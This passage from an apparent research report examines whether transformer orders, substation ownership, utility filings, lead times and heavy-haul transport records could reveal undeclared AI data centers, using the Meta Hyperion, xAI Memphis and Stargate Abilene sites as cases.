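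The claim about queues is also doubtful. Solid-state transformers waste less power, and Bontigui and colleagues calculate that the last phase would save about 69 MW at a site with a gigawatt of IT load. The grid would still have to supply the rest. SemiAnalysis reports that utilities postpone promised connections, for instance from 2027 to 2029, because they lack main power transformers and other high-voltage equipment, which the new units don't replace. However, a site that generates its own power at medium voltage may not need a transmission connection.

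Solid-state transformers could be easier to track than the equipment they replace. Far fewer companies make them, and an 800 V output has few large-scale uses, though Golden mentions truck charging as another market. A building with 100 MW of IT load would need 24 of the 4.2 MW units that the start-up Heron Power is developing, or 80 of Enphase's. Such an order would be stronger evidence of AI computing than an order for 64 ordinary transformers. Early US installations will also leave local records, because builders need special approval from local inspectors for each site until the US electrical code fully covers 800 V systems, which is not due to happen before its 2029 edition.

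This advantage may not last. Eaton bought a solid-state transformer company in 2025, and Google, Meta and Microsoft have written a common specification for power racks so that parts from different makers will work together. As the equipment becomes standard, builders will have more suppliers. A builder who wants to avoid attention can also keep using alternating current for now, because it can supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, which draw around 200 kW each.

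## Who orders and owns the substation transformer

The company that will use a data center's power often doesn't buy the high-voltage transformer that supplies it. The manufacturer's contract may name a utility, a construction firm or a landlord as the buyer. An observer who sees the contract can find the data center only if the buyer's name or the delivery address leads to it.

### The usual arrangements

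Four arrangements are common in the United States. The last column gives the name most likely to appear in a manufacturer's order book.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the transformer | Likely buyer on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility builds the substation | Data center, through a contribution to the utility | Utility | Utility |
| Data center builds it and hands it over | Data center, sometimes with later rebates | Utility, after the transfer | Data center company or its contractor |
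| Data center takes power at transmission voltage | Data center | Data center | Data center company or its contractor |
| Landlord provides power to a tenant | Landlord, who recovers the cost in fees | Landlord | Landlord or its contractor |

Who orders and owns the substation transformer depends first on the utility's tariff (its published rates and terms of service). A tariff usually sets the voltage at which a customer of a given size receives power, and the customer provides the equipment beyond the delivery point. Customers who receive power at transmission voltage typically pay a lower rate, because the utility doesn't have to supply a transformer for them.

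Tax can also favor owning the substation. US law generally treats a customer's contribution toward a substation as taxable income for an investor-owned utility, which usually passes the tax on to the customer. A data center that owns its substation avoids this charge and can deduct the depreciation. Ownership also lets a builder in a hurry choose its own contractor and pay extra for early delivery, without waiting for the utility's purchasing department.

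### Meta in Louisiana

Power for Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish will pass through two sets of substations, according to the *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) from Entergy, the local utility. At Entergy's Smalling substation, autotransformers (transformers whose two voltages share part of one winding) will lower the voltage from 500 to 230 kV. Eight lines will then carry the power to six substations on Meta's land, which presumably step it down to medium voltage.

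Entergy announced in June 2025 that it had broken ground on Smalling and that Meta would pay the whole cost (Entergy, 2025). Entergy therefore very probably buys and owns the transformers there.

Accounts differ on who will build and own the six substations on Meta's land. The Center Square, citing Entergy's application, reports that Meta will build them itself. Industrial Info Resources' *Louisiana Greenlights Massive Power Projects for Meta Data Center* reports that Entergy will build them but calls them customer-owned. The settlement calls them "Customer funded" and includes them among the projects that Entergy will enter in its plant accounts and offset with Meta's payments. A utility doesn't normally enter someone else's property in those accounts, so the settlement suggests that Entergy will own them. The settlement is the best evidence of the three because Entergy and the regulator's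 staff signed it, but it doesn't name the buyer of the transformers.

Even if Meta ordered the transformers, its name might not be on the contract. Entergy's customer is a Meta subsidiary called Laidley LLC, which opponents described as a recently created special-purpose vehicle, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*. An observer who found "Laidley" in an order book would have to work out who owned it. The financing behind a site can also change. In January 2026, two advocacy groups asked the commission to investigate a new financial arrangement for the campus (Earthjustice, *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, 2026).

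To strengthen the grid for Meta, Entergy is building a 60-mile line to its Sarepta switching station, where it will install a 1,200 MVA autotransformer. Anyone who traced Entergy's order for the transformer would find a switching station and would need the regulatory filing to connect the unit with a data center.

### xAI in Memphis

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, supplies the data center that xAI opened in a former Electrolux factory. MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) records two requests from xAI for 150 MW each. xAI paid for a new substation, which provided 142 MW of the first request, and was paying for a second substation to meet the other.

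Data Center Dynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee* puts xAI's spending on the first substation at $24 million. MLGW would repay this through monthly rebates and then take ownership. WREG reported that the utility's chief executive described the same repayment to the city council. Neither account names the transformers' buyer, but xAI was to build the substation and pay up front, so xAI or its contractor probably ordered them. If so, a search of manufacturers' records for MLGW's name would miss these transformers, even though the utility will end up owning them.

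The substation was supplying the site by May 1, 2025, less than a year after the project was announced, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The average wait for a power transformer was more than twice as long, so xAI must have found a quicker source, perhaps a unit in stock or a production slot that someone had already reserved. An observer looking for new orders with a Memphis address would have had months of warning at best.

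Public ownership of the utility may also have helped outsiders obtain xAI's utility bills. The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* used copies of them, which show that the company bought an average of $4.5 million of electricity a month in 2025. Its use rose in April, when it appears to have connected fully to the new substation. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average load was about 100 MW. The bills are better evidence of what the site was doing than a transformer order would be, but they exist only once a site is running.

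### Stargate in Abilene

At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the landlord, a developer called Lancium, provides the substations. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) reports that Lancium supplies the land and power infrastructure, Crusoe puts up the buildings, and Oracle and OpenAI install the computing equipment. Lancium charges customers a fee for each megawatt it reserves for them, whether or not they use the power (Lancium, 2025). The transformer contracts are therefore probably in the name of Lancium or its contractor, Mortenson, and need not mention the AI companies.

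According to Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development*, the contractor started building the first substation, a 200 MW station on a 138 kV line, in May 2022. This was more than two and a half years before Stargate was announced, so nobody who saw the transformer orders at the time could have linked them to OpenAI. Mortenson expanded the station in late 2024 with a transformer it moved from a nearby substation, so the expansion required no new order.

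Work on a second station, for 1 GW at 345 kV, began in 2025. It has five main transformers, including a spare in service. This matches the number calculated earlier for a gigawatt campus with 300 MVA units, although Mortenson doesn't give the transformers' ratings. Permanent equipment was late, so three of the five were temporary units. The whole station was running by March 10, 2026, and Mortenson expected to replace the temporary units by October.

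Eight transformers will thus have served five positions, so an observer who counted deliveries would overestimate the station's capacity by 60 percent. The three temporary units could later go to any site with suitable voltages.

Finding a landlord's site does not identify the tenant either. Lancium and Crusoe are developing another gigawatt campus in Childress County, Texas, for a technology company that EnergyCapital could not identify. An expansion at Abilene that the developers had planned for OpenAI and Oracle went to Microsoft instead, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026). The tenant's identity matters little to an observer who wants to know how much computing capacity exists and where, but it matters more to anyone trying to hold a particular company to a commitment.

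### Orders placed before there is a site

In a framework contract, a buyer and a manufacturer agree on prices, designs and approximate quantities for several years, and the buyer orders ("calls off") individual transformers as it needs them. The manufacturer knows the customer from the start but may not learn where a unit will go until it is called off. When the customer is a data center company, the total still indicates how much data center capacity the transformers could supply. Twenty 300 MVA units, for example, would be enough for four one-gigawatt campuses, with a spare at each. A utility could use the same number to replace old equipment or connect new factories.

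Utilities also keep spare transformers, and some share them with other utilities. The factory delivers these to a storage yard, perhaps years before anyone needs them. When a utility uses a spare for a data center and orders a replacement, the new order lists the yard's address. The factory's records then contain nothing about the data center, and only the utility's stock records can link the transformer to the data center.

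Some firms now pay a premium for production slots before they have settled on a site, according to Michael Novev of the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell, pv magazine reports. POWER magazine reports that construction contractors are reserving equipment earlier than ever. A contractor with several clients may reserve a transformer before deciding which of them will get it.

A buyer who holds a production slot and waits until the last moment to specify the voltages and capacity still gives the factory about half a year's notice of the design, because production takes that long, compared with 128 weeks for an average order. The buyer can keep the destination open even longer by choosing a common design, such as 345 to 34.5 kV, which would suit many places on the American grid.

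### What utility filings add

A utility that wants to build power plants or major lines for a data center usually needs its regulator's approval, and the case creates public records that a private purchase would not. Entergy applied to the Louisiana commission on October 30, 2024, and the commission published notice nine days later. Entergy broke ground on Smalling almost eight months after applying. The head of Entergy Louisiana testified that the company had to begin acquiring equipment with long delivery times in 2024, so an observer with access to manufacturers' order books might have learned of the project only slightly sooner than the public did.

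The case also produced far more detail than an order book would. The other parties and the commission's staff asked Entergy more than 1,400 questions, and the settlement describes each new line and substation. S&P Global reports that the commissioners approved it in August 2025 by four votes to one.

Some of the most useful figures remained secret. *Direct Testimony* (Kunkel, 2025), given for two groups opposing the application, describes a 15-year service agreement that Meta's subsidiary can extend to 30 years, but the public version redacts the data center's load. Readers could still estimate it roughly from the three gas plants' combined capacity, which the application gave as 2,262 MW. Entergy will report the customer's electricity use to the commission's staff each year, in confidence. A government monitoring the site could obtain those reports much more easily than a foreign observer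 could.

Regulators have less power over the customer than over the utility. The opponents asked the commission to make Meta and Laidley parties to the case because Entergy couldn't answer questions about the data center. Entergy replied that the commission had no jurisdiction over companies that aren't utilities. An administrative law judge rejected the request, partly because the commission could decide the case without the two companies.

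The substations that Meta is paying for in Louisiana did not require the commission's certification. They appear in the settlement because Entergy needed approval for the gas plants and the line to Sarepta. A data center that needed only a substation might connect without a commission hearing.

The substations will also barely appear in later rate cases, the proceedings in which a utility justifies its prices. Meta's contributions will reduce their value in Entergy's accounts to zero, so that other customers don't pay for them. The Sarepta line and a related upgrade, which Kunkel puts at nearly $550 million, will enter the rates that everyone pays. So when a data center covers all of its own connection costs, as consumer advocates usually want, its substation is harder to find in these records.

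Utilities may also withhold the customer's name. The Center Square reports that Entergy refused to say who would use $498 million of upgrades at an industrial park in Ascension Parish, but a commissioner then spoke at length about the Hyundai steel plant under construction there. The plant is therefore likely to be one of the users, which shows that a large unnamed customer can be a steelworks.

Even a prompt filing may come only just before the company's own announcement. The Madison Journal's *Filing notice* covers an application that Entergy made on March 25, 2026, to serve a new customer in northeast Louisiana. Two days later, Meta announced that it would pay for seven more plants (Blum, 2026, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*). If this was the same project, someone who read every utility notice would have learned of it two days before Meta's announcement.

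Less information is public in Texas. Lancium needed approval from the local utility, AEP, and from ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid. But its presentation shows ERCOT's requests and approvals for large loads only as monthly totals, with requests exceeding approvals by more than 1,300 percent. Most requests in such a queue may never become data centers. Much of the public detail about the Abilene transformers comes from the contractor's publicity, which a company that wanted secrecy could forbid.

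All three sites are in the United States, and their builders were willing to let the public know about them. In a country without open regulatory hearings, a state-owned grid company could order the transformers in its own name, own the substation and publish nothing. The data center's transformers would then be hidden among the other orders of the country's largest transformer buyer.

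## Telling data center orders from other demand

An observer with access to every manufacturer's order book would still have to distinguish data center orders from those for power plants, factories and the grid. Demand has grown fastest for generator step-up transformers, which go to power plants rather than to electricity users. US demand for them has risen by 274 percent since 2019, compared with 116 percent for substation units, according to POWER magazine.

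RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* attributes growing demand for grid equipment to large new loads, new power plants and the renewal of an aging grid. Data centers are among those loads, and they also lead utilities to build power plants. Other industries are expanding too. US spending on factory construction rose by 96 percent in three years, according to POWER magazine. Wood Mackenzie expects world demand for transformers to almost triple by 2034, so monitors will have to pick out an undeclared site's orders from a growing number of ordinary ones.

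### The Johns Hopkins study

Yao and Dvorkin (2026), of Johns Hopkins University, estimate how much equipment the US grid will need each year until 2030 and how much of it manufacturers can get the materials to build. *Cell Reports Sustainability* published their study, *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, in November 2026. They explain the method in the preprint.

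They start from federal records of when each American power plant began operating, and use fixed ratios to work out how much transformer capacity came with it. The probability that a transformer has failed by age t follows a Weibull distribution, a standard formula in reliability engineering:

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β]

Half of all transformers last longer than about 46 years under the more optimistic values (α = 49.6 years, β = 4.6), and longer than about 39 years under the pessimistic ones. Each year's requirement is the equipment for new plants and loads plus replacements for units that fail.

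Yao and Dvorkin then convert this requirement into tons of ten materials. A gigavolt-ampere of ordinary transformers takes 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper. They estimate how much of each material will reach American equipment makers from international trade and production tables. When a material is short, their model first allocates supplies to complete sets of equipment, then gives transformers priority over the electronics of power plants, data centers and electric vehicle chargers.

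The table compares the two main scenarios, with optimistic lifetimes in both.

| | Baseline | High growth |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in electricity demand | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Data centers in advanced planning that operate by 2030 | 75% | 100% |
| Data centers in early planning that operate by 2030 | 10% | 30% |
| Electric vehicles in 2030 | 33 million | 42 million |
| Transformer shortfall in 2030 | None | 14.5% |
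| Shortfall in all modeled equipment in 2030 | 16.0% | 28.5% |

In the high-growth case, the country needs 739 GVA of transformers in 2030, and 107 GVA of this goes unmet. The gap widens to 25 percent if trade disruption cuts material supplies from less predictable partner countries by 70 percent. It shrinks to 5 percent if utilities can load their existing transformers more heavily when conditions allow.

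The result depends heavily on the model's design. Yao and Dvorkin use materials as a stand-in for manufacturing and leave out factory capacity, skilled labor and test space. They also acknowledge that transformer shortages appear late partly because the model gives transformers priority. Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply of power transformers was already 30 percent short of demand in 2025. The 14.5 percent figure is better read as an estimate of the effect that a materials shortage alone could have by 2030.

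Two press reports, Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026) and Trapnell's *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (2026), say that data centers could account for as much as two-thirds of the equipment shortfall, and Trapnell attributes the claim to the researchers. The preprint gives no such share. Its closest figure is that 67.1 percent of demand for equipment on the user's side goes unmet in the high-growth case, which is a share of the demand for that equipment, not of the total shortfall. That equipment consists of data center transformers, data center backup power and vehicle chargers, and its unmet demand is 41.6 GVA, or about 15 percent of the total shortfall of 269.6 GVA. Data centers also add to the demand for power plants and transmission lines, so their full contribution is larger, but the preprint gives no figure for it.

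The ratios in the model are more useful for monitoring than the disputed share. A gigawatt of new generation comes with 1.1 GVA of step-up transformers and 2.25 GVA of transmission transformers, while a gigawatt of data center load comes with 1.25 GVA of its own. If a utility built a gigawatt of generation for a gigawatt data center, only about 27 percent of this transformer capacity would go to the data center. The rest would go to power plants and transmission substations, perhaps hundreds of miles away. So even when data centers cause a rise in transformer orders, the orders are a poor guide to where the data centers are.

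### What makers disclose about data center sales

Transformer makers have a commercial reason to tell investors about data center orders, because such orders are a sign of future growth, but the makers need not say much about the sites. For example, when Hyosung announced $287 million in orders for American AI data centers, it gave the data centers' locations only as the north and south of the country.

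Such a sum is hard to convert into a number of sites. The $124 million for 345 kV units would buy about 33 transformers at roughly $3.8 million each, the average for HD Hyundai Electric's Alabama plant. They could equip six 1 GW campuses with five units each, or eleven 130 MW sites with three smaller units each. The true price per unit could easily be half or double $3.8 million.

Totals for a whole market are even less specific. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) reports a Wood Mackenzie forecast that the yearly US market for data center electrical equipment could grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030, but the forecast covers switchgear as well as transformers.

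A maker's total also depends on how it classifies its customers. It may count transformers as grid sales if a utility orders them for a data center, and it will count them as industrial sales if a builder falsely claims they are for a steelworks. A total much larger than the announced projects seem to need can still be a reason to investigate, but doing so requires the individual orders.

### Features of an individual order

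Most power plants and wind farms wouldn't order a step-down transformer, but a chip factory, an aluminum smelter or a utility substation might. A data center builder may also not order one, because it may generate power on site. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that off-grid and temporary power projects still rely on many of the same components as grid-connected ones, particularly the components used to generate power.

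A builder could also misstate which way power will flow, by saying that a data center's transformer is for a wind farm. Transformers can carry power in either direction, and a wind farm that collects its output at 34.5 kV and connects to a 345 kV line needs the same two voltages as a data center on that line. Engineers at the factory might notice small differences, such as how the customer wants the voltage regulated, but would have little reason to question them.

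A transformer's voltages mainly indicate which grid it will connect to, so an observer could rule out regions without lines at the specified voltage. The lower voltage might also rule out a few users, such as a smelter that orders special transformers to feed its rectifiers directly. It would not distinguish a data center from a chip factory, because both can distribute power at 34.5 kV.

Fortune (2026) reports that companies also buy equipment before the electrical design is firm because delivery times are long. An observer may therefore see only a reserved production slot or a provisional design at first.

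The number of identical units is probably more informative. At an average of 1.3 transformers per design, at most 7.5 percent of designs can have five or more copies. (If 7.5 percent had five copies and the rest had one, the average would be exactly 1.3.) An order for five identical 300 MVA step-down transformers at one address would therefore be uncommon. A large smelter could place the same order, because molten metal begins to solidify if the power stays off for hours and the owner will want spare capacity. A chip factory has similar reasons, and a utility may buy several identical units for different substations. A builder who wants to avoid the pattern can order from two or three factories or vary the ratings.

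A delivery address helps most in identifying a data center order when it is an empty plot beside a transmission line. But new chip factories and steel plants are also built on empty plots, and the transformer may be for a utility substation that will serve several customers.

A buyer's name shows that an order is for a data center only if a data center company is ordering under its own name. Mortenson, which built the Abilene substations, also builds wind farms, so an order in its name could be for a data center or a wind farm.

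Urgency is weak evidence that an order comes from an AI company, because other buyers are often in a hurry too. Yury Dvorkin, one of the two researchers behind the Johns Hopkins study, told Trapnell that utilities have to outbid other buyers, including data center developers who "can pay a premium for speed". A utility that has lost a transformer in a storm also needs one quickly, as does the owner of a nearly finished chip factory. POWER magazine reports that the United States has begun phasing out tax credits for renewable energy, which gives wind farm developers a deadline.

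These comparisons apply to sites large enough to need a large power transformer. Koopmanschap and Barten also name hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges as users with similarly steady demand at loads of around a megawatt.

### How much a feature narrows the search

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions. Suppose that manufacturers receive 2,000 orders in a year and that 5 of them belong to an undeclared data center. An order picked at random then has a 0.25 percent chance of being one of the five. Suppose also that some feature, such as a batch of identical units, appears in 80 percent of the site's orders but in only 4 percent of the others, so that it is 20 times as common among the site's orders. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

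odds after seeing the feature = odds before × (0.80 ÷ 0.04)

The odds that an order is for the site start at 5 to 1,995, and multiplying by 20 makes them 100 to 1,995. That is a probability of 100 ÷ 2,095, or about 4.8 percent. The feature appears in 4 of the site's 5 orders and about 80 of the 1,995 others. An inspector who followed up all 84 would find the site, but 80 of the visits would lead to smelters, chip factories, utility substations and known data centers.

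A feature would have to be 399 times as common in the site's orders as in other orders to give an even chance that an order with that feature was for the site. Two features, such as identical units and urgency, could achieve this together if each were 20 times as common in the site's orders and they occurred independently among the other orders. Independence is unlikely because buyers who order several identical units tend to be building something large, so many of them will also be in a hurry. If urgency were only 3 times as common in the site's orders as in other orders for identical units, taking it into account would raise the probability from 4.8 to about 13 percent.

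Nobody has published such ratios for transformer orders. A government could estimate them from the past orders of known data centers, but those builders mostly had no reason to disguise their purchases, and the ratios would be lower for a builder who did. The ratios would also measure how data centers differ from other users, whereas the observer needs to tell undeclared data centers from declared ones. The observer might be able to do that by checking orders against a list of known projects, but not from any feature of the transformer.

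### Matching orders to known projects

The observer could try to match every order to a known project and investigate only the orders left unmatched. The table uses the same invented numbers, on the assumption that none of the undeclared site's five orders matches a known project and that the feature is as common among the unmatched orders as it was among all the others.

| Orders matched to known projects | Orders left | Chance for one order left | Chance if it also has the feature | Orders to investigate |
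|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0.25% | 4.8% | 84 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 1.25% | 20% | 20 |
| 1,800 | 200 | 2.5% | 34% | 12 |
| 1,900 | 100 | 5% | 51% | 8 |
| 1,980 | 20 | 25% | 87% | 5 |

Matching 90 percent of the orders to known projects cuts the number to investigate from 84 to 12, so it can be at least as useful as a good distinguishing feature. Matching also works when a builder's order looks ordinary, because it checks whether a known project needs the transformer.

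The observer would need a lot of data. Manufacturers would have to provide each unit's serial number, capacity, voltages, buyer, delivery address and delivery date. Utilities and large industrial users would have to provide lists of projects with the number and ratings of their transformers, and records of failures, retirements, spares and units in storage. The observer would also have to track transformers that owners resell or move. A national regulator might be able to collect most of this within its own country, but a private researcher could do so only for the few projects whose developers publish details, as those at Abilene did.

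Lists of data centers are incomplete. *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data* (Sattler, 2026) describes a critical lack of information about the number, size and location of American data centers, even among people who model the electricity system. Proposals are often confidential, and some owners conceal the locations of planned sites for security or competitive reasons. The estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide is also rough. Koopmanschap and Barten give its range as 335 to 1,325, and the researchers who made the estimate thought it was probably too low. Many lawful data centers would be missing from the list, so a hidden site's transformer order would not stand out merely because the site was unlisted.

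Lists of planned projects have the opposite fault, because they include many projects that will never be built. In the Johns Hopkins scenarios, only 10 to 30 percent of the data centers in early planning are operating by 2030. A transformer for an undeclared site could match one of the abandoned proposals, and the observer would wrongly attribute it to that project. A builder could create such a match deliberately by maintaining a plausible proposal that it does not intend to build.

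Spares and temporary units like those at Abilene create further room for error. If several declared campuses each ordered one more spare than they needed, a builder could collect enough transformers for an undeclared gigawatt site while every order still matched a declared campus. Inspectors could check for this by counting the transformers at declared sites, including those in storage.

Yao and Dvorkin propose a simpler comparison for grid planners: convert all planned power plants and large loads into yearly equipment requirements, then compare the total with what manufacturers can supply. An observer might instead compare those requirements with actual orders and look for an unexplained surplus. But the baseline and high-growth scenarios differ by 193 GVA of equipment in 2030 alone. Roughly 150 GVA of this is transformers of all sizes, about as much capacity as a hundred one-gigawatt campuses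 would need at their main substations. A single campus would be too small to detect within that uncertainty, so an observer has to match orders individually.

### Whether longer waits can reveal diversion

Harris and Harris predict that China would divert transformers to its own data centers. Longer waits for transformers would confirm this only if diversion lengthened them noticeably and a rise in ordinary demand affected them differently.

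A rough calculation shows how large the effect would be. If new orders jump ahead of everyone else's, the extra wait for the other customers is

extra wait = capacity of the new orders ÷ yearly output

Christoffersen estimates that world demand in 2025 was 2,672 GVA for units above 10 MVA, which can serve as a proxy for output. A gigawatt campus needs 1.5 GVA of transformers, and its order would delay the average customer by about five hours. Orders for a hundred such campuses would add about three weeks. If all those transformers came from Chinese factories, which have about 30 percent of world capacity, the factories' other customers would wait about ten weeks longer.

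Lead times already change by that much for ordinary reasons. Wood Mackenzie's average US lead time for power transformers fell by ten weeks between the first and second quarters of 2025. A hundred gigawatts of secret data centers in China could therefore lengthen waits for customers there by about as much as the US average changed in one quarter.

The long-term trend is no clearer. IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* reports that procurement times for power transformers and cables worldwide have almost doubled since 2021. Behr (2025), in *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*, reports Wood Mackenzie's estimate that waits had doubled or tripled since 2019, and Yao and Dvorkin cite a fourfold increase over the years before 2022. These sources cover different equipment and countries, and some quote averages while others quote the longest waits. NIAC's *Addressing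 the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, treats a published figure of 120 weeks as the extreme end of a range. Comparing that figure with a later average of 128 weeks could suggest a change that did not happen.

Comparing quoted delivery times across countries would be a better test. A buyer could regularly ask Chinese, Korean and European factories to quote for the same transformer. Rising world demand should lengthen delivery times at all of them, while Chinese factories diverting output to domestic customers should lengthen mainly the Chinese times. Chinese utilities expanding their own grid would have the same effect as data centers, so the comparison could at most show that Chinese customers were taking more of the Chinese factories' output.

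Trade policy would distort even this comparison. In August 2026, the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the US power system, according to RAND. If American buyers turned away from Chinese makers as a result, waits would shorten in China and lengthen in South Korea, which could hide a real diversion. Disrupted material supplies can also lengthen waits even when no one diverts a finished transformer, as the 25 percent shortfall in Yao and Dvorkin's disruption scenario suggests.

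Quoted delivery times also depend on the buyer. Dvorkin told Tuddenham that manufacturers will deliver first to "whoever can pay the highest premium". A small utility may be quoted a longer wait because it won't match a rival buyer's price, and that buyer could be a data center or another utility.

A delay to an order already scheduled would be stronger evidence than a longer quoted delivery time for a new one. At a plant the size of HD Hyundai Electric's in Alabama, which builds about 21 GVA a year, an order for a gigawatt campus that jumped the queue would delay the orders behind it by almost four weeks. Customers who compared their revised delivery dates might notice that a large order had displaced theirs. But they would first have to rule out a strike, a failed test or a late shipment of tap changers, any of which the factory could give as its explanation.

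## Moving a transformer by road, rail and ship

An order for a large power transformer may give only a contractor's name or the address of a storage yard, but the transformer must eventually be delivered to the substation where it will operate, and that delivery has a known date. Large power transformers are so heavy that the carrier needs special vehicles and permission from road authorities or railroads, and these arrangements leave records.

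### Weight and size

The U.S. Department of Energy lists the weights and dimensions of typical units. The table shows three of these units, with weights in US tons of 2,000 pounds.

| Transformer | Width × length × height | Listed weight | Estimated weight without oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MVA, 115 to 13.8 kV | 16 × 25 × 20 feet | 110 tons | 88 tons |
| 300 MVA, 345 to 13.8 kV | 21 × 40 × 27 feet | 185 tons | 148 tons |
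| 500 MVA, 345 to 138 kV | 45 × 25 × 30 feet | 335 tons | 268 tons |

The department doesn't specify whether the listed weights include oil. They probably do, because the dimensions must be for fully assembled units. A load 20 feet high would not fit under most highway bridges. The last column assumes that oil makes up a fifth of the weight, though the share varies with the design.

Weight is only a rough guide to capacity. A single-phase 300 MVA generator step-up unit weighs 225 tons, 40 more than the three-phase unit of the same rating in the table. A single-phase 500 MVA unit that converts between 765 and 345 kV weighs 235 tons, only 10 more than the single-phase 300 MVA unit.

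### From the factory to the foundation

Before a transformer leaves the factory, workers drain the oil and remove the radiators and bushings. They usually fill the tank with dry air or nitrogen to keep moisture out of the insulation. The oil and the smaller parts can travel on ordinary trucks.

In March 2026, a 750 MVA transformer for a direct-current line left Hitachi Energy's factory in Ludvika, Sweden. It was too heavy for the railway, according to Dagens PS's *Ludvika kan bli "världens kraftcentrum"*. A road vehicle took it to the lake port of Köping, a barge carried it to the seaport of Norrköping, and a ship took it toward Shanghai. Planning took more than a year. The company's head of transformer transport said that only one suitable road vehicle was available in Europe.

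The Ludvika transformer is much larger than a data center needs, so a 300 MVA unit would be easier to move. The transformer's reported weight was 446 metric tons and the whole convoy's was 820, so an observer who mistook the convoy's weight for the transformer's would overestimate it by 84 percent.

An imported transformer bound for an American site travels from the port by rail or road. The U.S. Department of Energy reported in 2014 that rail is more common, but railroads normally carry loads of no more than about 100 tons. Rail yards also sort ordinary cars by rolling them downhill and letting them bump together, which could damage a transformer. The heaviest units therefore travel on a Schnabel car, which separates into two halves so that the transformer can hang between them.

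North America had only about 30 Schnabel cars in 2014, and some manufacturers rented theirs out for up to $2,500 a day. The owners know where each car has been, so an observer could learn about many of the heaviest rail deliveries from a few firms. But most of these trips would be to power plants and utility substations, and a builder could avoid the cars by moving the transformer by road.

Road journeys are slow and often indirect. Carriers have to avoid weak bridges and shouldn't move a transformer on an incline, according to E&E News' *Hulking transformers prove a challenge for vulnerable grid*. The U.S. Department of Energy describes a 340-ton transformer carried on a 70-foot transporter with 192 wheels that occupied two lanes. Workers had to move wires, lights and poles out of its way.

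Moving a transformer a long way by road can take a lot of preparation. Soha's *Phát hiện khối kim loại nặng 250 tấn được vận chuyển*, a Vietnamese account based on a trade magazine, describes a 250-tonne transformer's 1,929 km journey in India. The carrier used an 18-axle trailer and built three bypasses around weak bridges and tight bends. Driving took about 30 days, and the whole project, including surveys and permits, took about 60.

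At the substation, a crew typically lifts the transformer off the trailer with hydraulic jacks and slides it along rails onto a concrete foundation. Technicians then spend weeks refitting the parts, filling the tank with oil and testing the unit.

### Permits and other records

Road permits are the most useful of these records. In the United States, the carrier needs one from every state on the route, and officials may inspect bridges before approving it. Pennsylvania treats a load as a "superload" if it and the vehicle together weigh more than 201,000 pounds. England requires a special order if the combined weight is above 150 metric tons. The table compares public access to permits there and in India.

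| Place | Who issues the permit | Who can request a copy | Normal time for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | State Department of Transportation, for state roads | US residents | 5 business days, or up to 30 days more |
| England | National Highways, a government-owned company | Anyone | 20 working days |
| India | Road transport ministry, for national highways | Indian citizens | 30 days |

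In all three places, the carrier applies for the permit and has to describe the load, the vehicle and the route, including its start and end. Officials use this information to check that the roads and bridges can take the weight. They don't need to know who will use the electricity, so the application may never mention a data center.

The freedom-of-information laws in all three places have exemptions for commercial secrets and for security, and officials might use either to withhold the permit for a data center's transformer. An observer who doesn't know about a particular delivery would also have to request all the permits for very heavy loads over some period. Foreign researchers can file these requests themselves in England, but they would need a local partner in Pennsylvania or India.

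Rail and port records are harder to get. American railroads must approve unusually heavy loads in advance, and the request normally lists the shipper, receiver, cargo, origin and destination. But the big freight railroads are private companies, so public records laws don't oblige them to release these requests. Ship-tracking services show when a heavy-lift vessel calls at a port, but not what it unloads. US import manifests often give the cargo's weight and the importer's name, but the importer can ask the customs agency to keep its name confidential.

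Road-closure notices are available without a request, and some are very detailed. In September 2026, the carrier Edwards Moving and Rigging began moving 53 superloads to Homer City, Pennsylvania, where a data center with its own gas-fired power station is under construction. Each loaded truck was 205 feet long and weighed more than 376 tons, according to CBS News' *53 trucks hauling oversized loads*. State troopers closed intersections as the trucks passed.

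Shore News Network's *Second Massive Superload to Crawl Through Western Pennsylvania Starting Monday* reports that the state published the second load's dates, roads, towns along the way and destination. CBS News' *Major traffic impacts expected across 3 western Pennsylvania counties* reports that the carrier also promised to post the next day's plan on Facebook every evening. The reports describe the cargo only as industrial parts, so it may have been mostly turbines and generators. The project was already public, but an observer who had never heard of it could have learned from these notices that someone was building something very large at Homer City.

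Other notices give much less detail. Maryland officials announced in August 2026 that a 560,500-pound transformer would pass through Baltimore and Harford counties on a Monday night, but they didn't publish its route (Clark, *560,500-pound transformer could slow Harford County traffic Monday*, 2026). Ohio announced that a 523,000-pound load would travel 127 miles from near Manchester, by way of Portsmouth and Piketon (J News Network, *Super load*, 2026). Details like these would help an observer estimate the destination even if a notice left it out.

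An observer can also try to combine reports. About a week after the Maryland move, *A single transformer weighing 250 tons crossed an ocean and a bay* (Albero Rojas, 2026) described a delivery to Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor is due to restart. That transformer had come by sea and then through two states. Harford County borders Pennsylvania, so both reports could be about the same unit, but the stated weights differ by 30 tons and many other sites lie in the same direction.

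### Deliveries as evidence of a hidden site

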